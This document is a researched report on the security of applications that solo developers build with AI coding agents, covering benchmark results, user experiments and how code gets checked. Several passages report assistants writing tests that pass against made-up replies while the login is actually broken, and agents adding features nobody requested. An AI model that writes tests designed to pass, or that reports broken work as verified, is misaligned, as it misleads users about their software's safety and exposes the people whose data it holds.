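# The quality and security of software that solo developers build with AI code assistants

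## One person, a code assistant and no second reviewer

A code assistant is an AI tool that writes or changes program code on request. Simple ones finish a line as a programmer types it. The most capable build a whole application from a description in ordinary language, so one person can make a working web application and open it to the public alone. A solo developer is someone who decides what the software should do, builds it and releases it, with no one else required to check it.

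Organisations that produce software usually require someone to check it before release. These checks, or institutional review, differ a good deal between firms, but common parts are a discussion of the design before anyone writes code, a colleague who reads each change, automatic scans and tests, a security team for the sensitive parts, and a release gate, where a named person or a set of tests must approve the new version. Many small firms skip half of these steps. A solo developer has none of them without setting them up alone, and the question is how good and how safe the resulting software is.

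Many newer assistants are coding agents, which plan the work, edit files, run commands and install other people's code with little supervision. In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for the most relaxed way of using them. He described accepting every change unread, pasting error messages back without comment and working around bugs the model could not fix, and judged the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". People soon applied the term to any programming with AI. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, reprinted Karpathy's post and objected to this broader use, reserving the term for building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026)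 similarly distinguishes AI-assisted programming, in which the developer stays responsible for the design and the review, from vibe coding, in which the person states goals and gives feedback while the agent makes most of the decisions, including those on which security depends.

### From request to release

Suppose a piano teacher wants a small web application where parents can book and move lessons and see what they owe. The teacher describes it in two sentences to a coding agent, which returns a plan with accounts, a calendar and an invoice page. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) built prototypes this way and reported on them in *Vibe Coding in Practice*. The plans they got back looked well structured but often omitted security, performance and reliability, and included attractive features that nobody had requested. The teacher sees a polished plan and agrees to it. In an organisation,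 somebody would first ask what a stranger could do with children's names and home addresses, and would write down who may see which data.

The agent designs the application next, though the teacher doesn't recognize this as a design stage. The agent picks a database and a login method, and decides where the application checks permissions. If the check runs only in the page in a parent's browser, each family sees only its own lessons on screen, but a person who contacts the database directly can read everyone's. A check on the server or in the database itself does not depend on what the browser sends. Both versions look identical to the teacher, and a design review is largely meant to establish which one the team is about to build.

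The weaker version contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should not allow. The flaw here is broken access control, a missing or faulty check on who may read or change something. It is one of the classes in the OWASP Top 10, the nonprofit OWASP's widely used list of the main security risks in web applications. Individual vulnerabilities can also be listed in a public catalogue under a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. CVE-2025-48757 is close to the teacher's case. Deng and colleagues recount that it concerns sites built with Lovable, a service that turns a chat into a hosted application. The access rules in those sites' databases were so weak that people could reach users' data without logging in.

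The agent then fetches packages, which are ready-made code that programmers share through a public package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package that other software needs to work is called a dependency. Packages have dependencies of their own, so one installation can bring in many that nobody chose. The teacher sees lines of text scroll past, whereas a firm might allow only approved packages or run a scanner that compares the installed versions with the CVE catalogue. Sometimes a model refers to a package that does not exist in the registry, an error known as package hallucination.

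After that, the agent writes the application itself. Seven early prototypes that Waseem and colleagues examined ran from 500 to 6,000 lines, which is a lot to read even for a professional. The tool typically shows each change as lines added and removed, with an option to accept them all. A colleague in a firm would read those lines, and a static analysis program would check them for known patterns of error without running them. Both would look for exposed secrets: passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a service. The booking application needs a key to send reminder e-mails. The agent may put it in protected settings on the server or in code that the browser downloads, where any visitor could copy it, and the reminders arrive either way. Willison warns beginners about this because avoiding accidental exposure requires understanding how the code works.

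The teacher tests the application by logging in, booking a lesson and checking that it appears in the calendar. This is a fair test of whether the software does what it should. Testing whether it blocks access it should deny requires creating a second account and trying to open the first family's invoices, as a professional tester would. The teacher then releases the application with one click, without any required check or approval, and nobody is assigned to watch for problems afterwards.

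Later changes carry their own risk. A parent reports an error, the teacher pastes the message into the chat, and the agent rewrites part of the application. In one project Waseem and colleagues studied, such a rewrite replaced the login mechanism of one component, and users could no longer get into the components that depended on it. That failure was easy to notice, but a rewrite that drops a permission check produces no error message. Normally, someone reading the code would catch it, or a regression test, which runs automatically after every change to confirm that existing behaviour still works. In another project, the assistant wrote hundreds of new lines each time it tried to fix a display fault, without fixing it. The team finally found a simple mismatch between two parts of the program by reading the code themselves, which the piano teacher could not have done.

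### The model, the user and the missing review

If the booking application leaks its data, the cause may be the code the model wrote, the teacher's lack of knowledge, or the lack of anyone to catch the mistake. These influences are separate, and each can make the software more or less secure. A good model may put the permission check in the right place unasked, where an amateur working by hand would have forgotten it. A user who knows about access rules will ask for them and can also use that knowledge to check the result.

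People released software without a second reviewer long before AI code assistants existed, and much of it had security holes. But a programmer who typed every line had at least seen every line, whereas with vibe coding it's possible that nobody has read the code. An assistant's effect on security is also hard to judge because it depends on what the same person would have made without it. A professional would have made a similar application but finished it later, while the piano teacher would probably have made a spreadsheet.

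Solo developers fall into at least two groups, those who can read code and those who cannot, and findings about one may not hold for the other. Karpathy is an expert programmer who chose not to read the code. By March 2025, Willison had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments, but he would not put code into a serious project unless he could explain it to someone else. Programmers like these can go back to reading the code when the stakes rise, although they still lack a colleague who would notice what they habitually overlook. People who cannot read code do not have that option. Willison advises beginners to keep to low-stakes projects and to ask someone more experienced, in effect a second reviewer, to look at anything others might use before sharing it. Many people fall between the two groups. A designer, for example, may understand the code for a page's layout but not its database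 rules.

### How many people build this way

Platforms publish figures on accounts, projects or changes to code, but none on the number of solo developers who build with AI. Most of these figures come from companies with a product to sell.

The largest numbers concern GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is stored and worked on. Its owner, Microsoft (2026), told investors in July that GitHub had 225 million users and that its code assistant, GitHub Copilot, had 50 million. *不写代码的人，正在涌入GitHub* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, compares the first figure with the research firm SlashData's estimate of 36.5 million professional developers worldwide and concludes that a great many GitHub users do not write code for a living. That is surely right, even allowing for people with several accounts. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI, since GitHub has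 always had students and hobbyists among its users and already had 100 million users at the start of 2023, two years before the term "vibe coding" was coined.

A pull request is a proposed code change that the people who maintain a project must accept or reject. According to GitHub data in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026), more than 40% of pull requests on the site in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. The true share is higher because GitHub can count only the agents it detects, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the finished code agents wrote. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that GitHub's totals generally cover private as well as public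 projects and don't measure quality. Rojas points out that an agent's pull request still goes through the same review as any other. In a project with one owner, however, the only reviewer may be the owner who requested the change.

Lovable's figures describe people more like the piano teacher. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the company's builders describe their roles as non-technical. Eight in ten survey respondents meant to earn money from what they had built, and over half said that they were building a business. The survey reached more than 14,000 users, according to Sramana Mitra's *The Next Challenge for Lovable* (2026). In June, the service had over 50 million projects and was gaining about a million a week, The Next Web reported. By September, the company's own count had passed 70 million, according to the investment-research firm Sacra.

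The figures on people's roles don't measure skill, and a founder or designer who ticks "non-technical" may read code fairly well. Some projects may be abandoned first attempts. Lovable reports an average of 720 million visits a month to everything built on the service, or roughly 14 for each of the 50 million projects, and a small minority of projects probably receives most of them. Some builders also don't work alone. The Next Web cites Lovable's chief executive as saying that more than half of the 500 largest American companies use the service, and their staff may have access to a security team.

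Only one of the available surveys covers working alone. In *The State of Startups 2026* (2026) by Supabase, a company that sells hosted databases, 61% of more than 2,000 respondents were solo founders. The sample includes only people who answered a supplier's questionnaire, so the percentage cannot be generalized to all start-ups, and a solo founder may still employ programmers. Taken together, the figures loosely suggest that millions of people who do not regard themselves as technical build software with AI. Nobody knows how many of them release it without a second person checking it.

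### Solo developers in the research data

The same gap appears throughout the research and is the main weakness of the evidence. Researchers choose their samples by what they can observe. Deng and colleagues, for instance, searched GitHub for files and tags that two tools leave behind, then kept projects in which AI had written the first recorded change and at least 90% of both the changes and the lines. This left 9,041 open-source applications, but the filter does not separate one person's projects from those of a start-up with five employees. Other studies choose projects by popularity, which underrepresents solo work because popular projects attract contributors.

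Contributor counts are an imperfect way to identify projects that one person built without a reviewer. One person can use two accounts, and a coding agent may be listed as a contributor, so a solo project can look like the work of a team of two. Conversely, a company may publish through a single account after reviewing the code in a meeting or on a private system, so reviewed code can look like solo work. Code copied from a chat window often leaves no trace of AI. Samples drawn from GitHub also miss people who never connect their Lovable projects to it, and they may well be the least technical developers.

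Each kind of evidence therefore covers part of the question. Tests on set tasks show what a model writes when a researcher asks for a particular piece of code, with no user or reviewer involved. Experiments give people the same task with and without an assistant, so they can separate the user's contribution from the model's, but only over hours rather than the life of a product. Audits of released applications come closest to what customers use. They can count flaws but are poor at explaining them, because the model, the user and the lack of review have all affected the code by then. Code histories show how often developers later repair, copy or discard what they wrote. A CVE entry or a breach report can establish that a flaw existed in software that real people used, but only where somebody looked, and few people will ever examine a small application such as a piano teacher's booking page.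 Measurements of invented package names give a model's error rate but don't show how often anyone tries to install those packages. Maintainers' accounts describe a burden on other people's projects, and the maintainers who write about it have probably borne more of it than most.

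## Tests of generated code on set tasks

Researchers can assess a code assistant most directly by giving it programming tasks and testing the code it writes. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with automated tests, which lets them compare many models on the same tasks.

### Working code and secure code

A security benchmark needs two kinds of test for each answer. Functional tests check whether the code does what the task requires, as the piano teacher's trial booking did. Security tests check whether the application refuses actions it should not allow, such as opening another family's invoices. An application that never shows anyone an invoice would pass that test but be useless, so researchers usually count an answer as secure only if it also works.

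The two scores have to be read together. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, present a benchmark called SusVibes. One of the coding agents they tested wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. The second figure alone might suggest that the agent wrote vulnerable code 88% of the time, but in 43% of the tasks its code did not work at all, and a developer would probably notice most of those failures. Someone who keeps only the code that works needs to know how much of it is secure:

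11.8 ÷ 57.0 = 0.207

Of the 186 solutions, 106 worked, and 22 of those (about 21%) passed the security tests. A developer who checked only that the feature worked would have accepted all 106, including the 84 that failed those tests.

The division also helps when comparing an old model with a new one. If the same agent had solved every task, and the same share of its solutions had been secure, its secure score would have risen from 11.8% to almost 21%. But the ratio can mislead, because a weak model may solve only the easier tasks. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the models on only the tasks that all of them had solved. On those tasks, 30% of the solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro were secure, against 18% for Claude Sonnet 4, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved far fewer tasks overall.

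Some older results do not allow this calculation. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions were vulnerable in situations chosen for their security risk. According to the comparison of benchmarks by Zhao and colleagues, the study did not test whether the code worked. People still cite the 40% figure, but it describes a five-year-old tool that completed short pieces of code.

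### SusVibes

The tasks in SusVibes are features that human programmers once built with a security flaw. Zhao and colleagues started from about 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes in open-source software and kept those from Python projects where the programmers had changed the tests along with the code. For each fix, they took the version of the project just before it, which worked but still had the flaw, and had an AI agent delete the feature. Another agent then wrote a request for the missing feature, in the style of an ordinary report to the project, without mentioning security. The agent under test receives this request and the incomplete project. The project's existing tests show whether the new feature works, and the tests from the fix show whether it has the original flaw.

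To check the tests, the researchers ran them on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail. The flawed human version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. Five software engineers then examined the security tests of the 200 remaining tasks, since a test written for one programmer's repair can reject a different repair that is just as safe. After they revised the tests, 186 tasks remained.

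The tasks come from 100 projects, including Django, a popular framework for building websites. They cover 79 types of flaw in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of mistakes that make software vulnerable. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solution to a task changes 175 lines on average.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models, each in three agent harnesses. A harness is the program that gives a model tools and standing instructions and runs it in a loop. The agents had up to 200 steps to run and revise their code before submitting a single solution. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks with a working solution, followed by the percentage with one that was both working and secure.

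| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 18.3 / 6.5 | 37.1 / 12.9 |
| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 19.9 / 8.1 | 50.5 / 10.8 |
| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 12.9 / 3.8 | 34.9 / 6.5 |

No combination of harness and model produced secure, working code for more than 13% of the tasks. An earlier version of the paper reported that 61% of the leading agent's solutions worked and 10.5% were secure, and people still quote those figures. Claude Sonnet 4's secure score was twice as high in the SWE-agent harness as in Claude Code. With SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4, about 15% of the solutions worked and were secure when the reference solution changed one file, but only two of 56 did when it changed several.

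The failures that Zhao and colleagues describe would be easy to miss in normal use. In Django, an agent had to rewrite the function that checks a password. Its version accepted the right password and rejected wrong ones, but it returned immediately if an account had no usable password. An outsider could use the difference in timing to learn which usernames exist. The repaired human version prevents this by doing dummy work for such accounts, so that the reply always takes about the same time. In Wagtail, a system for managing website content, an agent wrote the function that turns an editor's link into a link on the page. Ordinary links worked, but the function did not check the type of address, so a malicious editor could store a link that ran code in a visitor's browser.

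All the agents in the table had received a general reminder to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger versions with SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4. In the first, the agent read a list of the benchmark's flaw types, picked the relevant ones and wrote the code with them in mind. Its secure score rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its working score fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. In the second, the researchers named the exact type of flaw that the task was designed to test. The secure score rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the working score fell from 57.0% to 55.4%.

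The secure share of working solutions therefore rose from 21% to 29% with the agent's own list, and to 27% with the exact hint. More than 70% of the working code was still insecure in both cases, even though the piano teacher could not have given the exact hint. The agent was also poor at predicting flaws. It picked seven types per task on average, where usually only one applied, and still often left out the right one. Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions simple and tested them on one model from 2025, so better instructions or newer models may well improve security more.

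### Other benchmarks

The SusVibes tasks add a new part to a large existing project, whereas the piano teacher starts with nothing. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) come closer to her situation in *BaxBench*, where each task is to build the whole backend of a small web application, the part that runs on the server and handles requests and stored data. Their 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks in six languages. After running functional tests on each program, they attacked it with methods that security experts had prepared for that application, and searched its files for badly stored passwords and other secrets. A successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that withstands every attack may still have a flaw that nobody thought to test, so the secure scores are upper limits.

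Vero and colleagues tested 11 models. OpenAI's o1 was the best at writing working code, succeeding in 60% of cases. The highest score for secure code was 35%, from o3-mini, and attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs overall. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are out of date. The models were given exact technical specifications, because plain descriptions led to more functional errors. Few people without technical training could write such a specification, though they might ask a model to do it.

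*SecureVibeBench* (2025) covers programs in C and C++, languages in which memory errors can be especially dangerous. However, few people who build a booking page with an assistant will end up with a program in C. The tasks go back to the commit, or recorded change, in which a human developer first introduced a vulnerability. SusVibes starts from the version just before the repair, by which time the surrounding code may have changed a great deal. *SecureVibeBench* also searches for new flaws that the agent introduces, besides the developer's original one. This is useful because SusVibes counts a solution as secure if it avoids one known mistake, even if it has other flaws.

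Veracode, which sells application security tools and services, runs a simpler test and has repeated it on new models since July 2025. It gives models 80 programming tasks in Python, C#, JavaScript or Java without mentioning security (Vonk, 2026, *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*). It then checks the answers for four kinds of flaw: weak cryptography, SQL injection, cross-site scripting and log injection. In SQL injection, text typed by a visitor runs as a database command. In cross-site scripting, it runs as code in someone else's browser, and in log injection, it adds forged entries to the program's own records.

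Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports a security pass rate of about 55% and correct syntax in above 95% of the code. The published results do not include a functional score, and code with correct syntax can still do the wrong thing, so readers cannot calculate what share of the working code is secure. Veracode uses much the same method each time, which makes its test useful for following changes, although the company profits if customers worry about AI-written code.

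### Models from the second half of 2026

Models have become much better at writing working code since the SusVibes experiments. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, has run newer agents on the SusVibes tasks and publishes the scores. The table shows its results for Anthropic's models in one harness, Claude Code, so that changes of harness do not obscure the trend. Figures up to May come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The Fable 5 figures come from Compagna (2026), the Fable 5.1 figures from Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026), and the Fable 5.2 figures from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. The last column is the secure score divided by the working score.

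| Model | Tested or reported, 2026 | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February | 69.8% | 12.3% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
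| Claude Fable 5 | June | 59.8% | 19.0% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the models became much better at writing working code, but the share of that code that was secure hardly changed. It has since risen to 43% with Fable 5.1, roughly three times the share for Opus 4.6, but the rest of Fable 5.1's working solutions still had the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in the Codex harness, came just behind Fable 5.1, according to Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

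The 57% for Fable 5.2 is less reliable. Endor Labs removed 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the project's published repair from its training data, which probably explains much of the drop in its working score. SusVibes is particularly open to this problem because every task has a public solution. Compagna (2026) reviewed earlier runs in *Recall, not reasoning* and confirmed 182 cases in which an agent had recovered an existing repair, 137 of them from training. Corrections to the scoring reduced Opus 4.8's secure score in Claude Code from 23.5% to 14.5%. The clearest signs of recall were long comments copied word for word and CVE numbers that appeared nowhere in the task. A model that recalled a repair but wrote it differently could escape detection, so part of the recent improvement may still come from memory. Recalling a good repair is fine in everyday programming,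 but a model can't do this for a newly written booking application, because no repair has been published.

Endor Labs' runs up to June used an earlier set of 200 SusVibes tasks, so its scores in the table are not directly comparable with those in the paper. The harness also continued to affect scores. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026) reports that when Compagna moved Fable 5 from Claude Code to Cursor, its working score rose to 72.6% and its secure score to 29%. A solo developer may therefore gain about as much security from a different tool as from a newer model.

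A separate study from July 2026, funded by the security company Checkmarx, found a similar gap. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Ilya Kabanov ran four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The recent models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was meant to test.

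Veracode's test results show a less encouraging trend. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (Veracode, 2026) put the average security pass rate at 56% in July, almost the same as in spring. In October, Veracode (2026) reported a rise to 62%, the first rise it considered meaningful. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%, which the company said broke a previous high of 68%. However, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025, so the best score rose by only one point in about a year.

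The rise in the average was also uneven across categories. Vonk shows that between July and October, the pass rate rose from 87% to 87.4% for weak cryptography, from 83% to 83.7% for SQL injection, and from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting. These increases are too small to explain a six-point rise in the average, so most of it must come from log injection, the remaining category. Models still fail more than 80% of the time on cross-site scripting, the kind of flaw in the Wagtail example.

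Security has improved, but how much depends heavily on the test. The best agents now avoid flaws in SusVibes that almost all earlier agents repeated. On Veracode's shorter list of flaws, models were already good at avoiding two and have made little progress on cross-site scripting. None of these results supports assuming that a model that nearly always writes working code will write secure code nearly as often.

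### From benchmark scores to released software

Zhao and colleagues chose features in which a programmer had already made a security mistake, so the result that 79% of working solutions were flawed does not mean that 79% of AI-built features or applications are insecure. Much of the booking application, such as the calendar layout or the wording of reminders, offers little opportunity for a security mistake. The flaws also differ in how much harm they do. One that reveals that a username exists is much less serious than one that exposes every family's invoices.

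However, an application has many parts, and a single serious flaw may expose everything in it. Suppose that ten parts of the booking application handle private data and that an agent gets each of them right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In practice errors probably cluster, because an agent that misplaces one permission check may well misplace the others too. An assistant can therefore get most features right and still produce a large number of vulnerable applications. Estimating that number requires audits of released applications.

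These scores don't show whether AI agents write safer code than people do. SusVibes contains human and AI code for the same features, but every task began with a mistake by the original programmers, so by its rules they score zero on security, compared with 12% or 37% for an agent. If the researchers had instead collected features that agents had got wrong and people had later repaired, the agents would have scored zero. The comparison does show that capable programmers make these mistakes too, some of them in widely used projects. A fair test would give the same requests to programmers who had never seen the projects and run the same tests on their code, which SusVibes does not do. Vero and colleagues used human-written programs only to refine their attacks and check their tests.

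The tasks also differ from what solo developers build. The prototypes that Waseem and colleagues studied had at most 6,000 lines, a small fraction of the size of the average SusVibes project, and agents did better in SusVibes when they had to change only one file. A small new application may therefore be easier to secure, but it lacks the existing safety functions that an agent could reuse in a mature project. BaxBench's programs are closer in size to the prototypes, but they keep their data in a simple local database. They have no hosted database with access rules, which is where Lovable sites had the weakness that led to CVE-2025-48757.

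Finally, each benchmark scores code that no person has reviewed. The results are therefore too pessimistic for an experienced developer who reads the changes and runs a scanner. They are fairly realistic for the piano teacher, except that the teacher will go on to request dozens of further changes, any of which could remove a protection that the first version had. Better models will still need review as long as a large minority of their working solutions are flawed and look the same as the rest. Haynes estimates that Fable 5.1 produced verified secure solutions for about $10 each, but that having people review everything from the same run would cost roughly $7,800. Endor Labs has an interest in making review look expensive, but without tests written in advance for each flaw, someone does have to read all the solutions to find the secure ones.

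## Experiments and interviews with people who use assistants

People who use an assistant can reject its code, fix it or ask for something different, but they can also accept its flaws and add new ones. Experiments that compare people with and without an assistant measure the overall effect.

### Two early experiments that disagreed

Two such experiments appeared in 2022, both using versions of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues) found that people with the assistant generally wrote less secure code than people without it. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues) found little difference in security.

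Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people, mostly university students, and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI code assistant. After some failed a screening question or quit, 47 remained, 33 of them with the assistant. Everyone had up to two hours for short tasks and could search the web. Those with the assistant could also query it and copy its answers. The table gives the percentage of people in each group whose answer was fully secure, and the percentage whose answer was secure and also worked.

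| Task | Secure, with / without assistant | Secure and working, with / without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21 / 43 | 21 / 43 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3 / 21 | 3 / 21 |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12 / 29 | 6 / 21 |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36 / 50 | 24 / 43 |
| Format a number (C) | 21 / 14 | 0 / 7 |

Across the five tasks, about 11% of the answers written with the assistant were both secure and functional, compared with 27% of those written without it. In the signing task, the assistant often suggested libraries whose documentation included a warning that they were insecure. Participants submitted the code after running it and seeing that it signed the message.

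The groups were small, and 7% of the control group is one person. Perry and colleagues also ran a regression that adjusted for programming experience, student status and security classes. Its pooled result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the assistant's effect was not significant on any single task after correction for multiple tests. For the database task, the paper's text reports SQL injection flaws in 36% of answers with the assistant and 7% without, but its results table gives 21% for the control group. Only the 21% adds up with the other categories, and with that figure the difference would not be significant. The experiment is decent evidence that the assistant did harm, but it gives only a weak indication of how much.

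Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write up to 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C. Half had an assistant that suggested a few lines at a time as they typed. Three of the researchers then read all the code without knowing which students had used the assistant. The researchers tested whether they could rule out that the assisted group had over 10% more severe flaws per line than the control group. They could for functions that compiled, or translated into a runnable program (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

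Measuring flaws per line favours a tool that produces longer code. The assisted group averaged 2.21 severe flaws per function, slightly more than the control group's 2.09. It also finished more of the work, with 204 compiling functions against 139, so its programs contained 451 severe flaws in total, compared with 290 in the control group's. Whether that is a worse result depends on whether developers without the assistant would have written a safer program or left it unfinished.

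The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues also found no clear effect on security in their one C task. C programmers have to manage memory by hand, and students make so many mistakes at this that an assistant has less room to make things worse. In encryption, security depends heavily on choosing the right library, and someone who searches the web for one may come across a warning. The participants also used the assistants differently. In one experiment they could paste in whole answers under time pressure, while in the other they accepted short suggestions over two weeks and had tests to run. Because the samples were so small, some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

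Sandoval and colleagues also had Codex write the program alone and inspected five of the resulting programs. These had 2.02 severe flaws per function that compiled, about the same as the students' assisted programs, so the students did not noticeably reduce the flaw rate. In the assisted programs, 63% of the flaws were in code that the students had typed and 36% in suggestions they had accepted. The students had typed about 60% of the code, so the flaw rates of typed and suggested code were roughly similar.

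### From suggestions to agents

Like solo developers, participants in both experiments had no reviewer, but they could all program at least a little, and none of them released anything. The assistants they used differ even more from today's coding agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that in 41% of cases the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project. Claude Code and similar agents stopped to ask the user a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. An agent's user may never read the code, whereas a student who types 60% of a program has to understand a good part of it. The 2022 results therefore may not apply to agents, whose users could do better or worse than the participants did.

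Newer experiments still find that assistants help people get programs to work. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), programmers completed one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. More of those using Copilot produced working code for OAuth, a common standard for letting one service access an account on another. Participants were recruited through the hiring site Freelancer, so they may be closer to working solo developers than students are. The researchers could not guarantee that people in the control condition avoided AI, and this will get harder as assistants become part of ordinary programming tools.

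### Changing the code later

After release, a solo developer has to keep changing the code or find someone else who can. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a programmer could take over someone else's code. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them with an assistant. In the second, 75 other people extended those solutions without an assistant and without knowing who had written them. About 95% of all participants were professionals.

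The median time in the second phase was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster with AI to 38 minutes slower, so the data are consistent with a large speedup, no effect or a moderate slowdown. Borg and colleagues had wanted at least 128 people in this phase but had 75, which gave them only about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many participants also took breaks and had to estimate their working time afterwards. Code quality, measured by a score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, did not differ significantly either.

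People with assistants finished the first phase about 31% faster at the median, but they had been selected because they liked working with assistants, so the comparison was not random. Four of them added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a styling library, and still received one of the best quality scores, so code that scores well can still give the next person a lot to read.

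These results are mildly reassuring about professionals who use an assistant and submit code that passes a set of tests. They are weak evidence about the piano teacher's application. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and nobody in the first phase handed the whole task to an agent. The teacher could not have judged the first version, and would probably ask an agent to make the next change too.

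### How people check the code

Experiments measure outcomes but show less about how people reach them. Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, studied 20 YouTube videos about vibe coding. Seven showed people building software, with 254 prompts in about 16 hours, and 13 offered opinions. Some of the people building software performed for their audience. One said they would accept everything without reading it because that was what vibe coding meant, but they did look at some of the code.

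Four of the seven builders read at least some of the code, and all four were professional programmers. The three who read none were two people without formal training and a professional programmer working outside their field on a 3D game, who admitted not knowing enough about game engines to give good instructions.

Professionals who read the code read it selectively. One let the assistant write page styling that fell short of good practice, because mistakes there hardly mattered. Another checked the results of 28 of 54 prompts and asked whether a feature that let users add any header to a request created a vulnerability. The sample is biased towards people who call their work vibe coding. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that the experienced developers in its observations avoided pure vibe coding.

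One of the untrained builders worked for almost five hours without opening a file. Of the builder's 79 prompts, 43 contained pasted error messages, including 31 in a row, over about an hour, that contained nothing else. The builder was frustrated and openly doubtful, but let the agent run commands without asking permission and relied on it to identify the important errors. When two database operations interfered with each other, the builder proposed adding delays, although the usual remedy is a lock that makes one operation wait for the other. A delay can make such a fault rarer without removing it, so a quick test is less likely to reveal it.

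Automated tests can miss bugs if they don't check the right things. In one video, a professional saw that all the tests had passed and suspected that the AI had written them to pass. The professional then inspected the values in the running program, tried unusual cases and found a bug. Waseem and colleagues had a similar experience with a login system whose tests passed consistently although the login was broken. The assistant had tested the code against made-up replies instead of the real login, so the tests did not reveal that the system accepted invalid login tokens. The team discovered the fault only by trying the application by hand.

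For a broader picture, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice: Motivations, Challenges, and a Future Outlook*, reviewed 101 blog posts, articles and other informal sources. They extracted 132 accounts of how people checked AI-written code:

| What the account described | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skipping tests and review | 36% |
| Testing or editing by hand | 29% |
| Trusting the code without checking | 18% |
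| Asking the AI to check its own work | 10% |
| Sending errors back to the AI instead of debugging | 5% |
| Running the program to see whether it worked | 2% |
| Failing to check because of confusion | 1% |

These percentages are shares of accounts, not of people. One article could supply several accounts, and some came from writers describing what others did. The researchers also left out sources in which experienced developers reviewed the code critically and skipped no checks, so the selection favoured careless work. The percentages therefore can't show how common it is to skip checks, but the accounts illustrate how people justify a release. Many took the absence of error messages as a sign of quality.

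Others used stricter standards. In one of the videos that Chou and colleagues studied, a professional recommended writing the tests by hand, letting the model write the code freely and considering the job done once the tests passed. This works only for what the tests cover, so someone has to think of the unwanted cases, such as one family opening another's invoices. A person without formal training described asking professional developers to look for security problems, much as Willison advises beginners to do.

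### Whether users trust the code too much

People often say that users trust AI-written code too much. That could mean that users are too confident in it, that they accept too much of it, or that their finished programs have more flaws. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

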